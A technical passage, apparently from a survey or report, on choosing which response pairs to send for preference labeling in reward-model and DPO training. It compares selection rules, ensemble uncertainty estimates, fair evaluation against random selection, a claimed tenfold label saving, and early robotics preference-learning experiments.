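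Zhao and Jun object that these criteria ignore where an interval lies. In the example, the widest-interval rule selects A for labeling, although A's whole interval is above zero and its order is already fairly clear. The objection is decisive if a project needs only the order of each pair. It is weaker if the project needs the scores themselves, because A's gap could be anything from 0.2 to 4.2.

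Many implementations simplify the rule further. The weights *w* change whenever the model is refitted, so keeping them means recomputing the whole sum. According to *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of ways to estimate reward uncertainty, Das and colleagues drop the weights to avoid this recomputation. With fixed features, *H* then depends only on which pairs have labels, not on what the annotators answered. A team could therefore choose every comparison before collecting any labels, which is convenient but isn't active selection in the strict sense. The simplified rule also counts a label on D as much as a label on C, although the label on D carries less than a fifth as much information at the estimated gaps.

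### How much an answer would reveal

Information gain measures how much a label should reduce model uncertainty. Suppose that a program has *K* reward models that all fit the labels so far, and that model *k* predicts a chance *p*ₖ that the annotator prefers the first option. The expected gain from one label, in bits, is

$$S\Big(\frac1K\sum_{k}p_k\Big)-\frac1K\sum_{k}S(p_k),\qquad S(p)=-p\log_2p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

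If ten models all predict 50%, the annotator's answer is unpredictable, but the gain is zero because the models' predictions agree. If five predict 10% and five predict 90%, the average is still 50%, but the gain is 0.53 bits because the label helps show which five are right. The smallest-gap rule treats both cases the same.

Practical versions use simpler measures of disagreement. Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs*, pick the pair whose predicted preference probability varies most across sampled reward models, a rule they call infomax. Melikidze and colleagues use the difference between the highest and lowest plausible probabilities. In the four-pair example, that difference is 44 percentage points for A, 38 for B, 17 for D and 15 for C. B ranks far above D, even though D's interval is almost twice as wide, because the logistic curve is nearly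 flat at large gaps.

Dwaracherla and colleagues point out that infomax may keep refining the score of a response that earlier labels have shown to be poor. This is wasteful if the goal is to find the best response, but it may be useful if the reward model has to score every response, including bad ones.

### Settling the order of every pair

Zhao and Jun's greedy rule picks the pair with the most remaining uncertainty, which is the amount by which its interval would have to shrink to exclude zero:

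$$\text{remaining uncertainty}=h-g$$

B scores 0.6, C 0.2, A −0.2 and D −1.5. A negative score means the interval already excludes zero, so the rule treats the order as settled. The rule assigns the labels to B, where they can still change which option the model ranks higher.

The choice depends on how wide the program makes its intervals. Multiplying every half-width by the same number *m* changes the score to *mh* − *g*. The rule picks C if *m* is below 0.2, B if *m* is between 0.2 and 1.67, and A if *m* is above 1.67. It acts like the smallest-gap rule when the intervals are very narrow and like the widest-interval rule when they are very wide.

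The width of the interval matters in practice. The confidence interval in Zhao and Jun's proofs extends about 7.8 standard errors each way for 1,000 distinct comparisons and a 5% risk of error, compared with about 2 for an ordinary 95% interval. If the half-widths in the example are from ordinary 95% intervals, using the theoretical interval would make *m* about 4 and change the pick from B to A. If the intervals are too narrow, however, the rule treats some pairs as settled in the wrong order and returns to them only if labels on related pairs happen to move their estimates.

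### Searching for the best response

Double Thompson sampling, which Wu and Liu proposed in 2016 for dueling bandits, selects two responses to a prompt instead of scoring pairs. In Dwaracherla and colleagues' version, a language model writes 100 responses, and the program then takes these steps:

1. It draws one reward model *z* at random from those that fit the labels, and selects the response with the highest score, argmaxₙ *r*(*y*ₙ | *z*).
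2. It draws another reward model and selects that model's highest-scoring response.
3. If the two responses are the same, it repeats the second step. After 30 failed attempts, it picks the second response at random.

Each response's chance of selection reflects how likely it is to be the best, given the labels so far. Suppose that six of ten reward models rank response 1 first, three rank response 2 first and one ranks response 3 first. The program compares responses 1 and 2 about 71% of the time, 1 and 3 about 22%, and 2 and 3 about 8%. It almost never requests a comparison that includes a response no model ranks first.

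The same focus is a weakness in a project that needs accurate scores for poor responses, because dueling-bandit algorithms estimate those scores badly. The rule also tends to pair two strong responses whose labels are close to coin flips. Once all the models agree on the best response, the second response in the pair is drawn at random.

Random draws from several reward models also protect against early mistakes. Boltzmann exploration, a simpler alternative, uses a single reward model and picks responses with probability proportional to exp(*r*/τ), where *r* is the model's score for the response. Selection is close to random when the temperature τ is high and favours the top scores when it is low. Dwaracherla and colleagues tracked one prompt for which their simulated annotator preferred the first of two responses 57.5% of the time. After 40,000 labels, the model trained with Boltzmann exploration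 still favoured the second response. The model trained with double Thompson sampling had also favoured the second at times, but its interval still included the possibility that the first was better, and its prediction eventually recovered. This example illustrates the mechanism, but one prompt can't show how often it matters.

### Clear differences for DPO

Melikidze and colleagues designed two rules to find pairs with a large difference in quality. DeltaUCB picks the two responses with the largest plausible gap, using each response's upper and lower score bounds:

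$$\arg\max_{j\ne j'}\ \sigma\big(\text{upper}(y_j)-\text{lower}(y_{j'})\big)$$

In the example this is pair D, which has the highest *g* + *h* at 4.5, with A close behind at 4.2. A pair can score well either because its estimated gap is large or because the estimate is uncertain. Double reverse Thompson sampling has the same aim but uses random draws. It selects the best response according to one draw of the scores and the worst according to another.

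Both rules build on a hypothesis by Geng and colleagues (2025) that, for training a language model on pairs, the difference in quality between two responses matters more than how good either is. They therefore conflict directly with the rules that favour near ties. If the estimated gaps are right, about 47 of every 100 labels on C name the worse response, compared with about 5 on D, so a single label on D is a much more reliable training example. But a label on C carries 5.5 times as much information about the size of the reward gap. The usefulness of that information also depends on how uncertain the gap still is. Labels on B and C carry about the same amount of information, but only B's gap is still very uncertain.

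The conflict comes from how training uses the labels. Fitting a reward model with few features averages over many noisy labels, so wrong labels on near ties partly cancel out, and how often they occur shows how close the options are. DPO fits the same Bradley-Terry formula and should benefit in the same way with enough labels. But a project usually buys one label per pair, and a language model has enough parameters to learn the particular response that the label favours. A wrong label can then push training in the wrong direction, with no other label to correct it.

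Melikidze and colleagues offer a similar explanation, that large gaps give a less noisy training signal, but their experiments don't isolate this effect. Their labels always favor the response with the higher judge score, so they lack the random noise of the Bradley-Terry model, and pairs with large gaps differ from other pairs in more than the reliability of their labels. The two goals are also less separate than the theory implies, since DeltaUCB produced the best reward model in their tests as well.

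A weakness of the largest-gap rules is that a team pays annotators for answers that are easy to predict. The model already gives the likelier answer to D a chance of at least 82%. DeltaQwen, a method by Geng and colleagues, goes further and uses no labels. It pairs a response from a small Qwen model with one from a much larger Qwen model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. In Melikidze and colleagues' tests, this worked well for DPO but produced worse reward models than random selection. If a team only wants DPO pairs in a field where that assumption is safe, it may save more by doing without annotators than by choosing questions carefully.

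### Where the confidence intervals come from

All the rules except the smallest-gap rule and Boltzmann exploration need an estimate of model uncertainty, which a single trained reward model doesn't supply. A prediction of 50% could mean that the two responses are equally good, or that the model's training data contained nothing like them.

The most common solution is an ensemble, a group of *K* reward models that differ in their random starting weights. The program takes the mean of their scores as the estimate and adds and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation to get the bounds. Training *K* separate language models would take a lot of compute, so most projects use one pretrained model, the backbone, and train only small networks, called heads, on its features. Dwaracherla and colleagues used ten heads, each with two hidden layers of 128 units.

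Heads trained on the same labels tend to become alike, which would make the intervals too narrow. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) keeps the members different by randomly giving each label a weight of 0 or 2, separately for each member, so that each learns from a different half of the data. Dwaracherla and colleagues instead penalise each head for moving away from its random starting weights, by adding λ‖θ − θ₀‖² to its total log loss on the labels, where θ is the head's weights and θ₀ is their starting values. The heads agree where there are many labels, because the log loss dominates there, but their random starting points keep them different elsewhere. Dwaracherla and colleagues weaken the penalty as labels accumulate, because it matters most when labels are few.

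Heads can also give the same responses different scores without differing on how the responses compare. Suppose one head scores two responses 10 and 8, and another scores them 3 and 1. Both give a gap of 2, but the standard deviation of each response's score across the heads is 4.9. Adding these standard deviations gives an interval of 2 ± 9.9 for the gap, even though both heads give the same gap. Melikidze and colleagues add a penalty that keeps each head's scores centred on zero. A more direct solution is to compute the gap within each head and then measure how much the gaps vary.

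An epistemic neural network is a more general version of the same idea. It takes an extra random input, and each value of that input produces a different reward function. In a plain ensemble, the input is the number of the head. Some designs give each member a fixed random prior network and add its output to that of a trainable network. The trainable network learns to cancel the prior network's effect where there are labels, but the effect remains where there are none, so the members disagree there. Asghari and colleagues use 100 prior networks and 100 trainable ones.

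A Bayesian last layer needs no ensemble. It treats the final layer's weights as normally distributed around their fitted values, with covariance *H*⁻¹, which leads to the half-width formula for weighted sums. *H* has one row and one column per feature, so for the language models listed by Liu and colleagues it has between 590,000 entries (the smallest GPT-2) and 151 million (GPT-3), which is feasible. For all the weights of an eight-billion-parameter model, it would have 6.4 × 10¹⁹ entries.

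*RewardUQ* compares a Bayesian last layer, an ensemble of heads and two methods that fine-tune more of the language model. One of these trains an ensemble of small add-on weight matrices throughout the network. The other, Monte Carlo dropout, switches off random units at each prediction and measures how much the reward changes. The Bayesian last layer scores highest in most settings, but the ensemble of heads beats it on UltraFeedback.

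The starting model matters more than the choice among these methods. Methods with a frozen backbone do much better when that backbone has already been trained as a reward model. The reward models used in that evaluation had learned from about 26 million preference pairs, so a project that starts from one benefits from labels outside its own budget. *RewardUQ* assesses only the accuracy and calibration of the estimates, not whether better estimates lead to better choices of comparisons.

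### When every member is wrong

An ensemble can reveal an error only if its members make different errors. Heads on one frozen backbone all receive the same features. Suppose these features reflect the tone and length of a legal answer but not whether the cases it cites exist. Two answers that differ only in one invented citation then have nearly identical features, so every head gives a gap close to zero and the interval is narrow. A rule based on disagreement won't select that pair. The smallest-gap rule might select it, but the heads couldn't learn much from the label.

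Shared features can also lead all the members to make the same error. If most of the confident-sounding answers in the labelled data are good, every member may learn to reward confidence and overrate a confident wrong answer.

*Helping or Herding?* (2023) gives evidence that reward models in an ensemble can share errors even when each is fine-tuned separately. It reports that 25 reward models performed about equally well on familiar data but diverged on unfamiliar data. Models from the same pretraining run agreed much more than models from different runs. When one model was used to pick the highest-scoring output from a set, others from the same run also overestimated that output's reward. Changing only the fine-tuning seed therefore produced less useful disagreement than pretraining the models separately.

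Heads on a shared backbone can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten heads trained on the same data on top of a frozen Gemma model with two billion parameters. Their scores varied substantially, and so did their reward gaps, so constant offsets between the heads can't fully explain the variation. But heads that vary widely on some pairs can share the same error on others, and measuring their disagreement doesn't reveal shared errors.

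Using backbones from several unrelated language models would reduce the problem but require more computing. A precaution that requires less is to draw part of each batch at random, as Goldberger and Rudi's algorithm does with a share of its comparisons. Random draws can expose an error that every member shares, because they are chosen whether or not the members disagree.

### Batches and near copies

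Projects rarely refit the reward model after every label, because annotators work in parallel and training takes time. A rule therefore normally selects a whole batch from scores computed once, and the highest-scoring comparisons are often near copies of one another. Pairs with similar features have similar estimated gaps and half-widths, so if a question about refunds for a cancelled flight scores highest, five rewordings of it will probably come next. Labeling one of them would lower the scores of the others, but the whole batch is selected before any of it is labeled.

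Some set-ups limit the problem by taking only one pair per prompt. Dwaracherla and colleagues do this with batches of 32 prompts, and Asghari and colleagues do the same. The rule can then choose only which responses to compare, so it can't skip an uninformative prompt. Thompson sampling also adds some variety, because each pair comes from fresh random draws.

Design criteria deal with near copies directly, because the matrix *H* can be updated before any answers arrive. Suppose the pool contains many copies of A, *c* is 2, and the program leaves out the weights *w*. Selecting A once reduces the half-width of every copy from 2.0 to 1.41. This is below D's 1.5, so the program selects D next if D's features are unrelated to A's. Leaving out the weights may promote variety too strongly, because near copies aren't always wasteful when each answer carries little information. With the weights, a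 label on A counts for only 0.09, and the rule would select nine copies before moving to D.

D-optimal design applies the same principle to the whole batch by maximising the determinant of *H*. If the determinant starts at 1, one comparison might double it to 2. Adding an exact copy of that comparison would then raise it only to 3, while adding an equally informative but unrelated one would raise it to 4. Searching every possible batch is impractical, but repeatedly adding the comparison that most increases the determinant, and updating *H* each time, is guaranteed to achieve at least 63% of the largest possible increase in the determinant's logarithm.

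Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, extend this method to a language model in DPO training, where there is no fixed list of features. They describe each response by the gradient of its DPO reward, which shows how the reward would change if each of the model's parameters changed slightly. The rule picks the pair with the largest value of

$$\big\lVert\nabla r(y_1)-\nabla r(y_2)\big\rVert_{V^{-1}}$$

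where *V* plays the role of *H* and sums the gradient differences of the pairs selected so far. Adding each new pick to *V* immediately lowers the scores of similar pairs in the same batch. Since a full gradient is as large as the language model itself, they compute gradients only for a small set of add-on weights and compress them by random projection, for example to 8,192 numbers. The guarantee behind the rule applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that it carries over to language models.

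Lin and colleagues scale every gradient to the same length, because longer texts produce smaller gradients and the first version of their score would have favoured short responses. Other biases towards the unusual are harder to remove. A garbled response or a prompt that no user would write can look highly informative because it resembles nothing in the labelled data. A team that uses a diversity term should therefore remove such comparisons from the pool first. Otherwise, it will use some of its labels to learn preferences it will never need.

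## Measuring the saving against random selection

A selection rule that does well on one problem can do no better than random selection on another. Margin sampling selects the cases where a model's two most likely answers are nearly tied, which for comparisons is the smallest-gap rule. In *A Cross-Domain Benchmark for Active Learning*, Werner, Burchert and colleagues (2024) found that it was the best rule for text and tables but not for images. *Active Learning for Biodiversity Monitoring*, a review of 164 studies by McEwen, Zhang and Stowell (2026), cites an experiment on long environmental sound recordings in which margin sampling was the only one of seven rules that never beat random selection. A team can't tell from a rule's record on other problems how many labels it will save, so it needs a measurement from a similar task.

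### Running a fair test

A fair test runs the same project twice and changes only the rule that picks the comparisons.

1. Give both runs the same prompts, the same way of generating responses and the same starting labels.
2. Train the same model in the same way, and spend equal effort on tuning each run.
3. Record the score at several label counts, and continue the random run well past the point where the active run stops.
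4. Repeat both runs with many random seeds, which change the starting weights and the random draws.
5. Score the results on held-out prompts drawn from the expected use, with an evaluator that supplied none of the training labels.
6. Count every label, including those spent on tuning and testing.

With on-policy responses, the two runs can use the same procedure but not the same set of pairs, because their models diverge after the first update and then write different responses.

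A low label count proves little without a random run for comparison. McEwen and colleagues note that a project with several million camera-trap images, many of them near copies, can report needing over 99% fewer labels than the whole collection, when random selection might also have needed only a small fraction of the images. Seven of the studies they reviewed measured the reduction in labels and included a random baseline. The average reduction was 64% and the largest 89%, which correspond to savings by factors of 2.8 and 9. Most of that work was about recognising animals, where there is usually a right answer, so savings will probably be smaller for preferences.

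If an active-learning run is tuned more carefully than the random run it is compared with, the benefit of tuning can be mistaken for a saving from selection. In *Navigating the Pitfalls of Active Learning Evaluation*, Lüth, Bungert and colleagues (2023) tuned an image classifier's learning rate and two other training settings once, on the starting labels. With those settings, random selection beat the results originally published for several newer selection rules on two standard image datasets.

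Werner and colleagues show why the runs need so many repeats. They ran margin sampling 100 times on one dataset, where it did better than random selection on average. They then drew groups of these runs, treating each group as a separate published experiment. With three or five runs per group, margin sampling looked worse than random selection in some groups and much better in others. With fifty, every group came close to the true average. Three to five runs were common in the benchmarks they surveyed, and Lüth and colleagues used three. McEwen and colleagues cite a finding that the reported performance of random selection also varied, by as much as 13% between studies with the same dataset and settings.

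The test set has to be separate because active selection makes the labelled pairs unrepresentative. Suppose a rule picks near ties on which people split 55 to 45. Even the true reward function would predict only 55% of those labels, although it might predict 75% on ordinary pairs. Weighting the pairs can correct for this if the team knows each pair's chance of selection, but many rules take only the highest-scoring pairs, so most pairs had no chance of being selected.

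The evaluator should be independent of the annotator, because otherwise the annotator's biases can count as quality. If a simulated annotator is biased toward long answers, the algorithm that learns this bias fastest will get the highest score from that annotator. A second judge without the bias would reveal the problem.

Zhao and Jun meet several of these conditions in a test of how well reward models pick the best of several responses. They keep 1,000 test prompts out of the selection pool, repeat the experiment with 50 seeds, and report results separately for each judge. For each seed, they also draw a new 80% of the pool for the selection rules to choose from, which makes the result less likely to depend on one lucky set of pairs.

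Counting every label matters most when the training budget is small. Lüth and colleagues' tuning procedure uses a validation set five times as large as the starting set, so a project that starts with 500 labels needs 2,500 more for tuning. Suppose random selection needs 10,000 training labels to reach its target and active selection needs 5,000. The saving appears to be a factor of 2. If each run also needs 2,000 labels for testing, and the team uses another 1,000 to adjust the active rule, random selection needs 12,000 labels in total and active selection needs 8,000, which reduces the saving to a factor of 1.5. McEwen and colleagues report that almost none of the studies they reviewed counted validation labels.

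A project needs many extra labels to run this test on its own task. Each rule selects different items to label, so comparing four rules can require nearly four sets of labels. Lüth and colleagues call this the validation paradox, because choosing the most efficient rule may take more labels than the rule saves. They instead choose the rule and its settings on earlier datasets, then check them on datasets not used for that choice. A team that wants to reuse its labels for a later model should also test them by training a different model on them, because McEwen and colleagues cite evidence that labels chosen for one model don't reliably help another.

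### Turning a lead in score into a label saving

Experiments often report that active selection scored higher with the same number of labels. To convert this lead into a saving, a planner needs to know how fast the score rises under random selection. If each doubling of the labels adds *s* points and active selection leads by *g* points, random selection needs *g*/*s* more doublings to catch up, so

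$$\text{label saving}=2^{\,g/s}$$

If the score rises by 2 points each time the number of comparisons doubles, a 1-point lead over random selection equals half a doubling, or a 1.4-fold saving. A tenfold saving equals 3.32 doublings, so it requires a 6.6-point lead.

| Points gained per doubling | Saving from a lead of 1 point | Saving if the lead is really 0.5 to 1.5 points | Lead needed for a tenfold saving |
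|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.1 to 1.3 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 to 1.7 | 6.6 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.4 to 2.8 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 2 to 8 | 1.7 |
| 0.2 | 32 | 6 to 181 | 0.7 |
| 0.1 | 1,024 | 32 to 32,768 | 0.3 |

The calculated saving becomes very large when the curve for random selection is nearly flat. If random selection gains only 0.1 points each time the number of labels doubles, it needs ten doublings, or about 1,000 times as many labels, to make up one point. That ratio is correct but mostly reflects how little extra labels help under random selection. It is also very sensitive to errors in the measured lead, because the lead is divided by a small slope and the result is used as an exponent. A developer who would accept the slightly lower score doesn't save a thousandfold, because he would never have bought the extra labels.

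Even on a steeper curve, small leads are hard to measure. If scores vary between seeds with a standard deviation of 1 point, and each method is run three times, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of 0.82 points. At 2 points per doubling, chance alone would give an apparent saving above 1.33 or below 0.75 about a third of the time. Test labels add noise too. If the score is a win rate near 50% and each test label is one vote, detecting a 1-point lead takes about 19,000 labels for each model. Testing both models on the same prompts can reduce that number, because some of the noise cancels.

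The formula assumes that the curve keeps rising at the same rate, which may not hold beyond the data. If both runs stop at 10,000 labels and active selection leads by 6.6 points, the tenfold saving is a prediction that random selection would need 100,000 labels to catch up. It is safer to take the random run's final score and find how many labels active selection needed to reach it, because both label counts are then measured.

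The measured saving also depends on the target score. With a fixed pool, both methods end with the same labels once annotators have labelled every pair, so any saving eventually disappears. With a growing pool, the methods may level off at different scores. If random selection never gets above 80%, no number of labels will get it to 81%. McEwen and colleagues recommend explaining the choice of target and publishing both curves, so that readers can work out the saving at other scores. They also describe using the ratio of the areas under the two curves, which needs no target but doesn't measure how many labels are saved.

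Zhao and Jun convert their scores differently, dividing their selection rule's lead over a rival rule by how much the rival's reward model improves on picking responses at random. If random responses average 5.0, the rival model's picks 6.0 and their own model's picks 6.2, the improvement is 20%. This percentage compares the quality of the picks at one label count. Working out how many labels the extra 0.2 is worth would require the rival's learning curve.

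### How "Efficient Exploration at Scale" works

The largest claimed gain comes from a study that Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in March 2026. They trained a Gemma language model with nine billion parameters, which had already learned from example answers but not from preferences. They took prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics, summarisation and other subjects, using 200,000 for training, 1,000 for tuning and another 1,000 for the final evaluation. The simulated annotator built on Gemini 1.5 Pro gave one label for each training prompt.

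They compared four algorithms.

| Algorithm | Model that writes the responses | Choice of the pair to label | Final part (head) of the reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Two random responses | Weighted sum |
| Periodic | A model retrained after every 25,600 labels | Two random responses | Weighted sum |
| Online | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | Two of sixteen responses at random | Weighted sum |
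| Information-directed | The current model, updated after every 64 labels | The two of sixteen whose predicted preference varies most | Small neural network, plus an ensemble |

In all four, the reward model supplies the language model's training signal. For each response in a pair, the signal is the predicted probability that the response wins, minus one half, so it is positive for the likely winner and negative for the likely loser. Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then collapsed. Asghari and colleagues prevented this by adding a small positive constant, which they call an affirmative nudge, to every signal. Going back to a version saved before the collapse, or lowering the learning rate, gave worse results. They also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model, but could not make it competitive.

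For the final evaluation, the trained model and the starting model each answered the 1,000 reserved prompts. For each prompt, the simulated annotator gave the probability that it would prefer the trained model's answer. The win rate is the average of these probabilities. With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed algorithm matched the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000 labels.

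### Splitting the tenfold gain

The tenfold gain is the product of two ratios:

$$\frac{\text{offline labels}}{\text{information-directed labels}}=\frac{\text{offline labels}}{\text{online labels}}\times\frac{\text{online labels}}{\text{information-directed labels}}$$

The last ratio is the label saving from active selection, because the online algorithm picks its pairs at random from the same number of fresh responses. A horizontal line at the win rate that the information-directed curve reaches at 20,000 labels crosses the online curve at the number of labels random selection needs to match it. If that number is 40,000, active selection reduces the labels needed by a factor of 2 and the other changes reduce them by a factor of 5. If it is 100,000, active selection accounts for the factor of 5 and the other changes for the factor of 2.

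Asghari and colleagues plot both curves but don't state the crossing point. They write only that online learning and uncertainty-guided exploration "each offer enormous gains". *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a review in the newsletter The Weekly Salt, similarly reports that the periodic and online algorithms improve on offline training without closing the gap. Both ratios are therefore above 1, but the published figure of ten doesn't show how large either is. The periodic algorithm doesn't help split the gain at 20,000 labels, because it first retrains its language model at 25,600.

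The offline-to-online ratio reflects more than the benefit of fresh responses. The online algorithm also uses the affirmative nudge, and it trains the language model on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the sixteen responses as well as on the labelled pair. Offline training uses only random pairs. A project that copied the frequent updates but left out these changes might see a smaller gain, or suffer the collapse that the nudge prevents.

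The comparison between the online and information-directed algorithms better isolates the effect of the selection rule, though their reward models also have different heads. Asghari and colleagues report that giving the other algorithms a small neural network as a head did not improve them, so the head is unlikely to explain the gap, but they give no figures for this check. The ensemble, an epistemic neural network, affects the language model only through the choice of pairs, because its training leaves the rest of the reward model unchanged and a separate head provides the training signal.

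Two of their examples suggest how the choice of pairs could matter. In one, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. Among the sixteen responses, predicted preference varied least for the pair "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and most for "positive" and "Neutral." If fourteen of the sixteen responses had meant "positive" and two "neutral", a random pair would have contained both answers only 23% of the time. Most labels on random pairs for such a prompt would therefore give little information about which answer is right. In the other example, about a 1933 order on gold, the least informative pair differed by a few words.

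Both examples come from the reward model before it received any labels, when its ensemble heads still had random weights. At that stage, the heads disagree mainly about responses whose features differ. A simpler rule that picked the two most dissimilar responses might therefore achieve part of the saving without an ensemble. Adding that rule as a fifth algorithm would show how much the estimate of model uncertainty contributes.

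The study meets the main condition of a fair test, since one of its four algorithms uses random selection under nearly the same conditions as the others, and the researchers tuned all four. Its evaluation falls short because the simulated annotator supplied both the training labels and the final scores. The account of the experiment doesn't mention repeated runs, and it deliberately omits some details that another team would need to reproduce the results.

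The label count also excludes the judgments used for tuning. For offline training, Asghari and colleagues saved the language model after every 10,240 prompts and kept the version with the highest win rate on the 1,000 tuning prompts. A full run of 200,000 prompts gives about twenty versions, and comparing each with the starting model on every tuning prompt takes about 20,000 judgments, as many as the information-directed algorithm needed for training. If each algorithm needed 20,000 human labels for tuning, the totals would be 220,000 for offline training and 40,000 for the information-directed algorithm, and the gain would fall from 10 times to 5.5 times.

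### Where the thousandfold projection comes from

Asghari and colleagues also predict that their algorithm would need one million labels to match offline training with one billion. They fitted the same formula to both curves:

$$w(n)=1-0.5\left(\frac{n}{a}\right)^{-b}$$

Here *w*(*n*) is the win rate after *n* labels. The constant *a* is the number of labels at which the formula gives a 50% win rate, where the trained model is no better than the starting one. The exponent *b* sets how quickly the loss rate, 1 − *w*, falls. Each doubling of the labels multiplies that rate by 2^(−*b*).

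Setting the two fitted win rates equal gives *m*, the number of offline labels that matches *n* information-directed ones:

$$\frac{m}{n}=\frac{a_{\text{off}}}{a_{\text{info}}^{\,k}}\;n^{\,k-1},\qquad k=\frac{b_{\text{info}}}{b_{\text{off}}}$$

If the exponents were equal, *k* would be 1 and the ratio would stay constant at any number of labels. If the information-directed exponent is even slightly larger, the ratio grows without limit. A tenfold gain at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold gain at one million imply that *k* is about 2.2. The same formula gives a gain of about 15,000-fold at ten million labels, meaning offline training would need 150 billion.

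The flat-curve effect applies here. If, for illustration, the exponents were 0.10 for offline training and 0.22 for the information-directed algorithm, halving the loss rate would take 1,024 times as many labels offline but 23 times as many with the information-directed algorithm. Small errors in the fit also change the projected gain greatly. If the gain at 20,000 labels were still tenfold, the projected gain at one million would be about 240 with an offline exponent of 0.12 and about 8,400 with an offline exponent of 0.08.

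The projection goes far beyond the data. The measured curves stop at 200,000 labels, one for each training prompt, so the offline curve has to hold for another factor of 5,000. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. Some prompts have a short correct answer that the starting model already gives. If one prompt in ten were like this and the simulated annotator treated the two answers as equal, no algorithm could get above 95%. If a curve levelled off there, the gain would be well below the projection, or far above it if offline training levelled off first.

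The projection is worth taking seriously because the gap widens within the measured range. Asghari and colleagues argue that the usual plots of win rate against labels hide differences in how fast algorithms improve, and that putting labels on a logarithmic scale makes these differences visible. They put the gains in earlier work at a factor of 2 to 5, on a narrower range of prompts. In a 2024 study from the same group, Dwaracherla and colleagues kept the language model fixed, so they could not test what happens when selection and fresh responses improve together. Further gains may also be possible, because the new algorithm chooses responses but not prompts. A growing advantage is therefore plausible, but its size at one million labels is not established, and a planner should not budget on it.

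### What human annotators would add

Human labels would test whether the saving holds when the noise doesn't follow the Bradley-Terry formula. The simulated annotator has consistent tastes and never gets tired. McEwen and colleagues report that rules based on uncertainty tend to pick the cases that experts find hardest, and that experts skip some of these or mark them as uncertain. A test with people should therefore record the time spent and the comparisons skipped, as well as the labels.

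It would also show whether frequent updates are practical. At 64 labels per update, 20,000 labels take 313 rounds, and the model can't write the next responses until the previous labels arrive. If each round took an hour, labelling would take thirteen days around the clock. With offline collection, annotators can label the whole file in parallel.

A full test would be expensive. Running the online and information-directed algorithms five times each, with 20,000 labels per run, would take 200,000 human labels, the same number that the offline method used in the simulation. The final comparison would cost much less, because it would need only about 2,400 votes from people who hadn't supplied training labels to estimate, to within 2 percentage points, how often one finished model beats another.

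A cheaper first step would be to check the simulated annotator against people. People could label 1,000 pairs picked at random and 1,000 picked by the information-directed rule, and the researchers could compare those labels with the simulated annotator's probabilities. If the match were much worse on the rule's pairs, the measured saving would probably overstate the saving with human labels.

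## What tests in robotics and simulated control found

Simulated robots and video games come with a score, such as how far the robot has walked. Researchers can hide this score from the learning algorithm, use it in place of a person to label comparisons, and then check how well the trained robot does on it. This makes it easy to repeat tests of whether choosing comparisons carefully beats choosing them at random. Researchers have run such tests since 2017, with very uneven results.

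### Thousands of labels for neural networks

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) first showed that human comparisons could train large neural networks to control robots and play games. Contractors compared pairs of clips, each one to two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average per comparison.

In eight simulated tasks, robots learned from 700 human labels per task. With the same number of simulated labels, they did nearly as well as robots trained on the true score. Human labels ranged from half as efficient as simulated ones to equally efficient, except on one task where they did better. In seven Atari games, programs trained on 5,500 human labels per game had less consistent results, and in one game the program never got past the first level. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip, which has no ready-made score,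 from 900 labels that took less than an hour of a person's time.

The algorithm trained three reward models on different resamples of the labels, drew ten candidate pairs for every pair it sent to the annotator, and kept those on which the three predictions varied most. To test this rule, Christiano and colleagues replaced it with random selection, using 700 simulated labels on the robot tasks and 5,500 on the games. On some tasks, the rule gave worse results than random selection. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation that set out to explain these mixed results, found that the benefit of active selection depends strongly on the environment and the task.

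Label noise can't be the cause, because the simulated annotator always preferred the clip with the higher score. Three models may have been too few to estimate variance reliably. If all the candidate pairs were equally uncertain and the models' predictions were normally distributed, the top tenth by estimated variance would still look 3.3 times as uncertain as the average by chance, and the rule would in effect be choosing at random. This could explain the lack of a gain but not a loss, which might arise if the rule favoured odd clips whose labels give little information about the behaviour the robot needs to learn.

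The timing of the comparisons had a much clearer effect than how they were chosen. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, the reward models captured only part of the goal. In Pong, for example, the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to win them, and repeated the same volley endlessly.

Christiano and colleagues also doubted that saving more labels would be worth much in their setting. They estimated that the computing for one game cost about $25 and that 5,000 labels cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, so halving the number of labels would have saved about $18.

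### A few hand-made features

In *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Dorsa Sadigh and colleagues used a much simpler reward model to teach a simulated car to drive. The reward was a weighted sum of a few hand-written features, such as speed and distance from other cars, so the algorithm had only a few weights to learn. For each question, it computed two new drives, within the car's physical limits, that would make the answer as informative as possible. In simulation, this method learned the weights faster than asking random questions or choosing from ready-made drives. The researchers then tested it with real people.

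Their rule scored a question by how much of the space of plausible weights the answer would rule out, based on whichever answer ruled out less. A good question splits the plausible weights in half, but showing the same drive twice scores just as high. The answer is then a coin flip whatever the true weights are, so it halves the probability of every set of weights. The formula counts this as ruling out half the space, although the algorithm has learned nothing.

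*Asking Easy Questions* (2020), by Erdem Biyik and colleagues, replaced this score with information gain, which is zero for the duplicate and low for comparisons that people find hard to decide. Biyik and colleagues reported that the questions were easier to answer and learning was faster, both in simulation and with people.

The person has to wait while the system computes an ideal question. Biyik and Sadigh addressed this in 2018 by generating varied questions in batches, although this made each label somewhat less efficient.

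### Annotators who make mistakes

Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, returned to neural networks and asked what happens when the annotator is less than perfect. They built six simulated annotators for two walking tasks and two tasks with a robot arm:

- One always prefers the clip with the higher score.
- One follows the Bradley-Terry model.
- One gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however large the gap.
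- One skips a comparison when neither clip shows anything useful.
- One answers "equal" when the scores are close.
- One is short-sighted and gives more weight to the end of the clip. A moment 22 steps before the end counts a tenth as much as the final one.

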